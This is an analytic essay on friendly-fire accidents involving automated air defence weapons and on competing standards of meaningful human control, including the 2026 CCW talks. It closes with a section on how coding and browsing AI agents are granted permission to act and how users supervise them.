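Researchers disagree on what to count. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, an article on software and military accidents, counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%. In the third, an F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. That was friendly fire, but Patriot did not shoot, so Hawley's 18% is the better measure of how often Patriot fired at the wrong target.

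The Defense Science Board looked at opportunities for error instead, and estimated that possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units numbered in the millions. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there were three million observations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous error. The expected number of errors would be 3,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 3. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 95%.

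Testers would struggle to establish a rate that low. By a common rule of thumb, if they see no errors in *n* independent trials, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To show that it is under one in a million, they would need three million trials without an error.

None of these rates counts failures to stop real attacks, so an army could reduce Patriot's friendly-fire rate to zero by switching the system off. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a US barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers, more than nine times as many people as died in the two shootdowns of 2003.

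### When people do the identifying

Friendly fire caused 24% of US combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993). Most of the incidents had little to do with automated weapons. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* attributes about 61% of them to ground forces firing on other ground forces and 36% to aircraft firing on ground forces, which leaves about 3% for all other incidents.

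The 24% also reflects how little damage the enemy did. Iraqi fire, not counting mines, destroyed or disabled fewer than ten US combat vehicles, according to GulfLINK's *Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Pentagon's account of the cases involving depleted uranium ammunition. With so few losses to the enemy, even a modest number of mistakes makes up a large share of the total. Better detection may also have raised the figure. Most of the soldiers hit by American tanks at first blamed the Iraqis, and investigators learned otherwise because depleted uranium leaves a radioactive trace around the hole. Armies whose ammunition leaves no such trace may have recorded some of their own hits as the enemy's.

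One of these incidents shows that a required approval can add little protection. Before dawn on 27 February 1991, two American Bradley fighting vehicles were shooting back at Iraqi soldiers who had attacked them with rocket-propelled grenades. Nearby US tank crews thought they were under fire, received authorisation to shoot, and destroyed both Bradleys, killing one driver. The Bradleys had strayed about a kilometre into the neighbouring brigade's sector. Whoever gave the authorisation presumably had little to go on except the tank crews' own report.

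People can also misidentify a target they see in daylight. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people.

### Four accidents with air defence weapons

Headlines about automated weapons often group together accidents with quite different causes. On the afternoon of 25 February 1991, the crew of the British destroyer HMS *Exeter* saw smoke on the Kuwaiti shore and warned nearby ships of a probable missile. The smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up (Parken, 2023, *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*). The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses a missile's radar. The chaff came down between *Missouri* and the frigate USS *Jarrett*, whose Phalanx gun was in automatic mode. It locked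 on to the chaff, fired, and hit *Missouri*. The Navy reported only superficial damage.

The gun selected the wrong target, but people had raised a false alarm, set the gun to fire by itself and put chaff in front of it. They had good reason to be nervous, because Iraq had fired a real missile at *Missouri* that morning. During that attack, the crew had switched all four of the battleship's own Phalanx guns to automatic. None of them fired, so a list of accidents would not include them.

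The other well-known Phalanx accident happened during an exercise on 4 June 1996 (Newdick 2021, *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*). The Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an A-6 Intruder that was towing a practice target. The accident was mainly a human error, because an officer gave the firing order too early, although the gun then tracked the aircraft instead of the target behind it.

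In October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatla and killed nine soldiers. Some early press reports suggested a computer fault, but the official inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. If the inquiry was right, no person or machine misidentified a target. The accident is then evidence about maintenance and where people should stand during live firing, but it provides little evidence about machines that choose targets.

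Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 is closer to the *Vincennes* case. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence unit shot it down minutes after take-off from Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed US troops, and its forces expected retaliation. According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved its mobile launcher and failed to realign it with north, so the airliner appeared to be approaching from a different direction. They said the operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the required permission. Many of the dead were Canadian citizens or residents, and Canadian officials objected that Iran had not explained the underlying causes. Iran's account also suits senior commanders, because it puts most of the blame on one crew.

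| Accident | What went wrong with the target | Who or what released the shot | What else contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jarrett* and *Missouri*, 1991 | The gun locked on to chaff | The gun, in automatic mode | False missile warning |
| Bradleys, 1991 | Tank crews misjudged who was firing | Tank crews, with authorisation | Bradleys in the wrong sector |
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Pilots misidentified helicopters by eye | Pilots | Not covered here |
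| *Yūgiri*, 1996 | The gun tracked the towing aircraft | An officer, too early | Aircraft still within the gun's reach |
| South African gun, 2007 | No target involved | Apparently a mechanical fault | People in the line of fire |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Operator misread an airliner's track | Operator, without permission | Misaligned launcher, failed communications |

The first row is the only one in which a machine both chose the wrong target and fired without a person's order. These cases were chosen for their variety, so that proportion has no statistical meaning. But they show that "an automated weapon was involved" is a poor description of an incident's cause.

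### Kuwait and the F-16 in the Gulf

Early reports often get the cause of an incident wrong, as some seem to have done when three US F-15Es were lost over Kuwait in March 2026. All six crew members survived. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which can mean fighters as well as missile batteries, but rumours soon spread that a battery was responsible. On 5 March, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) described a "general consensus" that a Kuwaiti Patriot was to blame, and linked the incident to the debate over fully automated weapons.

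The Wall Street Journal had already given a different account on 3 March, citing three people familiar with early reports. One of them, a US official, said that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had launched three missiles at the American jets, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026). The same day, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that ground fire was no longer the leading theory.

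Video that appeared a few days later, apparently genuine but unconfirmed, supports the newspaper's account. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) describes it as showing an F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E. The damage also looked like that from a small heat-seeking missile fired from behind. Janes still called the claim about a single fighter uncorroborated, and Central Command does not seem to have published a final finding.

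A fighter was therefore probably responsible, and nobody outside the investigation knows why its pilot fired. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that such a missile launches when the pilot presses the trigger, and that an accidental launch might explain one loss but not three. He wondered whether a ground controller had directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft. If so, the mistake could still have begun with a mislabelled radar track, even though a person made the final decision to fire at close range. The Kuwaiti case is therefore weak evidence for or against automation.

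Even less information is available about the US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and survived. Two days later, in its first public explanation, Central Command cited a preliminary assessment that attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The command did not identify that aircraft as a fighter, and it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Until investigators explain who or what selected the target, the loss should not be counted as either a machine error or a human error.

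On the day of that announcement, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 jet downed after being mistakenly targeted* (2026). A researcher who searches future records for the old term will miss incidents. As worded, the new term could also cover strikes on civilians, so counts from before and after the change may not be comparable.

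### Training or procurement

Even when the facts are settled, people disagree about which of them to call the cause. Inquiries tend to look first at the last people who could have prevented the accident, then at their training. Hawley goes further back, to the Army's culture and the way it assigned its crews. Ding thinks most research still begins too late, because it looks at what militaries do with a system after they field it, when contractors and procurement officials have already made most of the decisions that affect safety.

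Ding criticizes the "waterfall" model of development, in which officials fix the requirements, contractors design and build the software, and users try it out near the end. By then a redesign is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides problems users would have spotted early, and leaves known problems unrepaired.

In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the Aegis contractor RCA, wanted the system's display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment, and he recalls screaming at his boss about the indicator. Aegis went to sea without it, and the crew of *Vincennes* later misreported a climbing airliner as descending. Jaffe also recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements ended in a single meeting of a few hours.

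Dhahran is a good example of a failure caused by a known problem. Patriot's computer lost timing precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long. Ding takes this as evidence of a gap between the contractor and the users, which seems right. But a clear instruction to restart the computer regularly might also have prevented the deaths, so the case supports an explanation based on training and procedures too.

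Ding compares this theory with two older ones. According to "normal accidents" theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems that are very complex and leave little slack between one step and the next. According to the literature on "high reliability organisations", some organisations avoid such accidents through experience, a safety culture and deference to expertise. Ding concedes that both fit parts of the record. For example, the false missile track that may have led to the F/A-18 loss in 2003 looks like an unforeseen interaction, and the Patriot crews were inexperienced.

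The weakness is the choice of cases. Ding examines three sets of accidents. The third is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* with a tanker, in which ten sailors died after confusion over touch-screen steering. All three involved waterfall development. Many military systems that never had a serious accident presumably did too, and without counting those nobody can tell how much the method raises the risk. The one contrasting case is software that the US Air Force developed with constant feedback from users and used to schedule flights out of Kabul in 2021. Its engineers fixed an outage within 12 hours during an airlift of more than 120,000 people. That repair is impressive, but the software was a planning tool in a 17-day operation and did not have to distinguish jets from missiles. Ding acknowledges both limits.

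Some evidence points to training as a cause, and procurement alone doesn't explain it. In 2013 the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, found that training still did not prepare Patriot operators for complex engagements, as it had found with two earlier software versions. The Army had transferred many of the test unit's experienced operators just before the test. Better software development would not have kept them in the unit, but it might have produced a system that needed less expertise, as Ding argues.

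These explanations are more compatible than they appear. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* treats the Tornado shootdown as a chain in which several systems failed at different points. If the accident needed a wrong label, a missing IFF reply and a crew that trusted the label, then removing any one of these conditions would have saved the aircraft, so it makes no sense to divide the blame by percentage. Ding makes a good case that procurement belongs in the chain and that inquiries neglect it, but the cases do not show that it mattered more than training. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the inquiry into the *Gettysburg* shootdown found both rushed training and failed equipment.

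### Secrecy and hindsight

Some of this disagreement persists because the evidence is secret or was never collected. The Defense Science Board had access to classified material but still wrote that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes" of the 2003 incidents. In the 1991 war, Patriot units did not routinely run data recorders, apparently for fear the recorders would cause malfunctions.

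Incident reports also reflect who writes them. Ding argues that military officers usually staff the inquiry boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. The official *Vincennes* report is 153 pages long and refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times, but never mentions RCA. Counting names is a crude test, since the captain did turn the firing key, but RCA's complete absence is hard to explain if the board seriously considered responsibility for the design of the displays. A tally of causes from official reports would probably include too many operator errors and too few procurement errors.

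Hindsight also distorts the record. Once people know how an engagement ended, the clue that mattered stands out from dozens that didn't, and an old warning looks like a prediction. Jaffe's recollections have this problem, although the missing indicator is not in doubt. Ding partly guards against hindsight by using a General Accounting Office report on Aegis testing. The auditors did their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, before the airliner was hit, and found that crews in tests could often guess the direction, timing and type of the next threat.

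This shows that the concern was real at the time, but not that unrealistic tests led to the shootdown. The auditors also examined five other systems, and comparing the later accident records of all six would be a fairer test of the auditors' warnings.

### Near misses

The largest gap in incident records is probably the mistakes that somebody caught. Ding writes that pilots in 2003 feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft. Very few of those occasions are in the public record, and the F-16 incident is there because the pilot fired at the battery.

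Without records of near misses, outsiders can't tell how well human supervision works. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Patriot's computer labelled 100 friendly aircraft as missiles during the war and crews shot down two of them. The crews would have caught 98% of the computer's mistakes. If the computer had mislabelled only four aircraft and crews had still shot down two, they would have caught half. The public record would show the same two shootdowns in both cases.

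Frequent radar locks suggest that there were more than four errors, but a lock is not a wrong label, and a crew may have held fire for reasons unrelated to the label. An army could settle the matter by logging every label an operator corrected and every engagement an operator stopped. Publishing only the totals would reveal little about how the weapon classifies targets and would give outsiders a first estimate of what the operators contribute.

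## Testing whether human control is meaningful

People disagree about what makes human control meaningful. Some look at the moment of firing, others at the whole process that leads up to it. Even a complete log of the errors that operators caught would therefore not be enough to show whether their control was meaningful.

### The main standards

Article 36 first called for meaningful human control in April 2013, in a paper on British policy. In a memo that November, *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the group said what such control requires. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area and why a particular object has become a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack, and those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. In a later paper for the group, quoted by Bode and Watts,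 Heather Roff and Richard Moyes did not count pressing a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" as control.

An assessor applying this standard must first decide what counts as one attack. If each launch is an attack, Patriot in automatic mode fails because nobody acts to start it. If the attack begins when the crew switches the battery to automatic, the crew has taken the required positive action, but so has anyone who switches on any other automatic weapon. The requirement can therefore exclude an automatic weapon only if each launch counts as a separate attack.

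The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets the American standard and replaced a 2012 version. Deveraux's 2026 monograph for the Army War College still measures weapons against this policy. The directive requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the word "appropriate" sets no minimum. A commander can also exercise judgment by choosing a weapon carefully and then leaving it alone, which would not be control in Article 36's sense.

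Other parts of the directive contain more that an assessor can check. The military must test a weapon realistically against an enemy who adapts, and the services must certify that operators are suitably trained. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Patriot's standby arrangement of 2003 would probably have failed that last requirement, if Hawley is right that the tactical director did not realise that readying the launchers would release a shot.

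The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different three to approve them again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks are exempt from these approvals, provided they select equipment, not people, as targets. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx all seem to fit this exemption, although Patriot and Aegis have had the best-known accidents. They would still have to meet the directive's rules on testing, training and design. The directive does not cover mines, so it would not apply to CAPTOR.

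The ICRC puts more weight on limits. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It would limit the use of other autonomous weapons and require effective supervision, with a chance to intervene in time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from 18 November, calls on states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Under this standard, much of an assessor's work would be comparing a weapon's settings with the permitted limits, which is simple for anyone allowed to see the settings.

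The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a more exact meaning in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

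A weapon could in principle meet the tracking condition with nobody at the console, and could fail it even with an attentive operator pressing the button. An assessor could check for tracking with pairs of test cases that differ in one fact people care about. The invented Aegis rule fails such a test because it treats a sea-skimming missile and a friendly jet with a broken transponder alike, although the crew has good reason to treat them differently. But somebody has to think of the right pairs beforehand, which is difficult.

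### What practice has done to the operator

Bode and Watts tested the idea of meaningful control against weapons already in service, using their catalogue of 28 air defence systems and a study of five failures: the shootdowns of three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, and the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003. They concluded that automation had moved operators from active control to passive supervision, leaving them a role that was both minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators have less to do than before, but they have to judge in seconds whether a complicated machine has made a mistake.

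Bode and Watts draw on work by SIPRI, the ICRC and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to distinguish control through a weapon's design, control through the conditions in which people use it, and control through the way operators and machines work together. The campaign considered none of these sufficient alone but did not rank them. Bode and Watts consider the third decisive. For it, operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of over-trusting it. Operators should also be able to abort an attack. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise calls users' functional understanding "a key component of meaningful human control".

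The five failures support the claim about complexity well. In the Patriot cases, for example, crews did not know about errors that the developers had seen in tests. They also show that an operator's control can become meaningless, and some of the reasons why, but five failures can't show how often that happens.

They also argue that decades of such practice have created an unspoken norm that a small role for the operator is acceptable. An unspoken norm is hard to test, but the American exemption for supervised local defence looks like a written version of it. The US Army's decision to stop using Patriot's automatic mode and the Navy's practice of requiring a human action before a launch are evidence against such a norm. Militaries evidently can take authority back from a machine after accidents, but it is less clear that they have given operators more information to base their judgments on.

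### Control spread over planning and command

Many military writers think this approach puts control in the wrong place. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) and earlier work that militaries exercise control through the whole targeting process. Commanders set objectives, staffs choose and check targets, lawyers advise, and planners match a weapon to each target. A pilot who drops a guided bomb on coordinates that others have prepared may know little about the building below. If only the pilot's knowledge counted, much ordinary bombing would lack meaningful human control. Work and Deveraux make related arguments about autonomous weapons.

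Bode and Watts agree that meaningful control involves several people at different stages and is not limited to one operator's decision. But they reject the idea that good design or planning can make up for an operator who can't judge a specific target.

The loss of the Tornado in 2003 partly supports both sides. Most of what went wrong was in place before take-off, so the people involved earlier clearly had a lot of control, as Ekelhof's argument would predict. But they used it badly, and none of them seems to have seen how the problems would combine. An assessor who accepts distributed control therefore also has to check whether each person's knowledge reaches the next person who needs it.

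The bomb also differs from a searching weapon in that the pilot's planners chose a particular building rather than only a description of a target.

### Fast defence

The other common reply is that automatic defence saves lives when people are too slow. A ship's crew has no time to judge a missile flying at 900 metres per second, so a rule requiring them to judge it can't save the ship. Bode and Watts want international law to fix their three conditions as hard boundaries for developing autonomous weapons. Taken literally, this seems to forbid automatic defence against that missile, because nobody could scrutinise the computer's choice in time.

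Few campaigners have gone that far. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that systems such as Iron Dome and Phalanx operate within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

This reply is convincing during a raid by fast missiles in airspace clear of friendly and civilian aircraft, but it doesn't justify keeping the weapon in automatic mode at other times.

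### Questions an assessor can ask

The standards overlap enough to yield five practical questions:

- **Knowledge:** What do the people in control know about this target, its surroundings and the machine's typical errors, apart from what the machine tells them?
- **Time:** How long do they have to use that knowledge, counted from when they notice the target?
- **Power to stop:** Can somebody prevent or abort the attack, and does that still work if communications fail?
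- **Limits:** What types of target, area and period did people set, and how well could they predict what would meet those conditions?
- **Responsibility:** Who understood the risk, had the authority to reduce it, and would have to answer for the result?

An assessor would need different evidence for each condition. Training records and test results would help show whether operators know enough about the weapon, and timed exercises would help show whether they have enough time to decide. A manual may show that an abort control exists, but only a drill with the communications link cut would show whether it works when the link fails. For responsibility, the useful document is an order, dated before the attack, that names the person responsible.

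The table applies the questions to three of the weapons described above. The Patriot column describes practice in 2003. The Aegis column assumes the most automatic setting and the invented rule about low, fast objects from the north-west. The loitering munition is a Harpy.

| | Patriot in automatic mode | Aegis under a doctrine statement | Harpy searching an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Little beyond the computer's label, and training that taught crews to trust it | The crew entered the rule, but may not fully understand how it interacts with others | The type of radar, but not which one or who is near it |
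| Time | Between a few seconds and about a minute | Perhaps hours to write the rule, but often under a minute to veto a shot | Possibly days before launch, none afterwards |
| Power to stop | Yes, even after launch, though mostly all or nothing | Yes, by veto or by disabling the launchers | None |
| Limits | Target type, with criteria too broad for Iraq | Speed, altitude, range, bearing and IFF reply, which the crew can change | Radar type, area and a flight of up to nine hours |
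| Responsibility | Spread over developers, planners, commanders and crews | The commanding officer | The commander who ordered the launch |

Patriot operators can stop an attack but have little knowledge to help them decide when they should. Harpy's commander may know a great deal before launch but can do nothing afterwards. A veto is of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it, so scoring a system by adding up its good answers would hide these weaknesses.

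### Where the standards disagree

These verdicts, which no official body has issued, seem to follow from the standards if an assessor treats each launch or strike as a separate attack.

| Standard | Patriot | Aegis | Harpy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Fails | Fails | Probably fails |
| US directive | Exempt from senior review, but falls short on training | Exempt from senior review and probably acceptable | Could pass after senior review |
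| ICRC | Acceptable type of target, weak supervision | Probably acceptable if the rule is narrow | Acceptable type of target, no chance to intervene |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails both conditions | Meets tracing, meets tracking only in part | Meets tracing, meets tracking only while the surroundings stay the same |
| Bode and Watts | Fails | Depends on the time available | Fails |

The verdicts on Patriot differ the least from one standard to another. The practice of 2003 fell seriously short of every standard, even the American one, which did not yet exist. The tracing condition is the most revealing here because the developers who understood the danger thought catching errors was the job of the operators, who did not understand it.

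The sharpest disagreement is over Harpy. The American directive does not require a way to recall a weapon that keeps to the time and area its commander intended, so a short search over a remote battery could comply. Bode and Watts would reject the same search because, when the weapon dives, nobody understands the situation or can abort the attack. The dispute is whether a decision made before launch can count as a decision about a target that nobody has yet found.

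Whether human control of Aegis is meaningful depends more on how the captain uses it than on the software. A captain who enters a narrow rule for the ten minutes of a raid, with good information about friendly aircraft, could arguably satisfy everyone except Article 36. If the same captain leaves the rule active all day in a busy strait, the tracking condition fails badly, and the ICRC would have good reason to object to the duration.

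Article 36's demand for a positive action is the easiest to verify, but it is a poor guide by itself. Captain Rogers met it by turning a key before *Vincennes* fired on the airliner, although he was wrong about almost every important fact. An automatic gun that destroys a real missile fails it because no person acted to fire the gun. The demand for information is a better guide, but outsiders find it the hardest to check.

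### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have argued about these standards since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. An expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible instrument, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows that states interpreted that result differently. Russia called human control important but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to each state, and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Austria, which wanted negotiations on a binding protocol, complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared.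 Britain wanted to preserve the consensus, and China asked for a mandate acceptable to all. Turkey had already told the expert group that the wording on control should not require constant direct human control, and that the work should not lead to a binding treaty.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine countries abstained. But the resolution referred to "an instrument", which need not be binding, so a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots is a better measure of support for a treaty. The campaign counts 98 states in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist describes them as supporting a treaty or being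 open to negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028. The conference opened on 16 November and ran into the early hours of Saturday the 21st.

The fullest account of the last night is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published by Lex International, a group that favours a treaty. At about 2 a.m. the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Much of this happened in private, so who objected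 to what is less certain than the result.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide later whether it is binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also says the rules could be legally binding or optional. The United States had favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations, and that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

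### How the draft would treat weapons already in service

The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person sets the target's parameters in advance. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair added the clause on preset parameters to meet concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the definition. An Aegis ship is therefore not excluded just because its captain wrote the doctrine statement.

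The word "can" also affects which existing weapons the definition covers. Before the group adopted its final report in September, its chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed to do, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on purpose but had not adopted them. Patriot would therefore count even though the US Army no longer uses its automatic mode, and so would Phalanx, Trophy and the Super aEgis II, whichever mode the buyer has chosen. The SGR-A1 probably would not, because it could apparently only alert an operator.

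Loitering munitions could fall inside or outside the definition. The chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have selected themselves, such as a particular formation. A weapon that attacks only such a group seems to fall outside the definition. A weapon that selects targets within a class, as Harpy does with radars, falls inside it. The December draft also left open the possibility of excluding certain types of system later, so a state could still seek an exemption for air defence.

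A weapon can meet the definition and still be legal. The draft prohibits weapons that can't comply with the law of war, and any use whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as that law requires. For other weapons and uses, it requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgement" with Article 36's "control". States disagree about how much this phrase allows. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the chair asking whether people could exercise such control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, the draft is consistent with much of Ekelhof's argument, and a weapon like Harpy could comply.

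The detailed measures tend to support that reading. Under them, states should limit targets, duration, area and the number of engagements. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. Because of "and/or", a munition that nobody can recall might comply if it destroys itself when its search ends. Another measure would restrict use to "military objects". Read literally, this would count against letting a sentry gun fire automatically at people, but the wording is loose and states would probably dispute that interpretation.

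The draft's most relevant measures for older air defence weapons cover training, understandable displays, automation bias and incident investigation, all of which figured in the Patriot and Aegis accidents. The draft words most of these as things states "should" do, and the September report may have changed some of them, since Austria complained about deleted paragraphs. The draft also says states should review any modification that significantly affects how an existing weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. Patriot's software update after the 2003 war would presumably have required such a review, and the reviewers would have had to consider the update's poor results in operational testing.

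## How AI agents are given permission to act

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks by acting on software, websites or other systems. Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, while browsing agents click through websites, fill in forms and buy things. Developers of these agents also have to decide how much control people keep. They choose which actions need the user's approval, and the user can change many of these settings.

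### What the settings allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that, by default, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, must manually approve each action. In practice, this applies to actions that change something, since the agent can read a project's files without asking. Users can write standing rules that allow or forbid particular commands. They can also turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent do almost anything without asking.

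Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, relies more on a sandbox, which limits what the agent can technically do. OpenAI's 2025 documentation distinguishes the sandbox from the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask for permission. In the usual setting, Codex edits files and runs commands inside the project folder without asking, but needs approval to work outside the folder or go online. If a user tells Codex never to ask but leaves the sandbox on, actions that would go beyond its limits fail.

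ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, uses a web browser and can shop. OpenAI trained it to ask the user before taking steps with real consequences, such as a purchase, and to refuse some risky tasks, such as bank transfers. On certain sensitive sites, including email, the user has to watch the agent work, and it pauses if the user leaves.

| Agent and setting | Runs freely | Needs approval | Blocked | If the user does not answer |
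|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | Reading files | Edits and most commands | Whatever the user's rules forbid | The action waits |
| Claude Code, full auto-approval | Almost everything | Almost nothing | Little | The action goes ahead |
| Codex, usual setting | Work inside the project folder | Going online or outside the folder | Nothing outright, if the user approves | The action waits |
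| ChatGPT agent, as released | Most browsing | Purchases and similar steps | Some high-risk tasks | The action waits, and on sensitive sites all work pauses |

The Codex sandbox is a firmer limit than ChatGPT agent's request for confirmation. The operating system enforces the sandbox whatever commands the model issues, while the request for confirmation depends at least partly on whether the model classifies a step as consequential.

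### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's study is the most detailed public account of how people use such settings. It covers sessions in Claude Code and a sample of nearly a million separate actions by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops, whether because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted.)

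Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence of careful monitoring. Someone who has turned off approvals can stop an action only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if the person paid no more attention than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions presumably liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

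In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action.

Most turns are too short for monitoring to be a burden, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. According to Hawley and colleagues, even motivated operators can watch effectively for only half an hour when little is happening. A later Anthropic analysis put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which gives people a strong reason to stop reading every request.

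Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A better agent needs less correction, so this decline does not by itself show that staff became careless.

Part of the supervision comes from the agent, which can stop to request human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code requested clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to do so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of the stops Anthropic examined, the agent offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it requested approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

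Of the actions taken by other companies' agents, 80% appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of actions, or about 8,000 in the sample, looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

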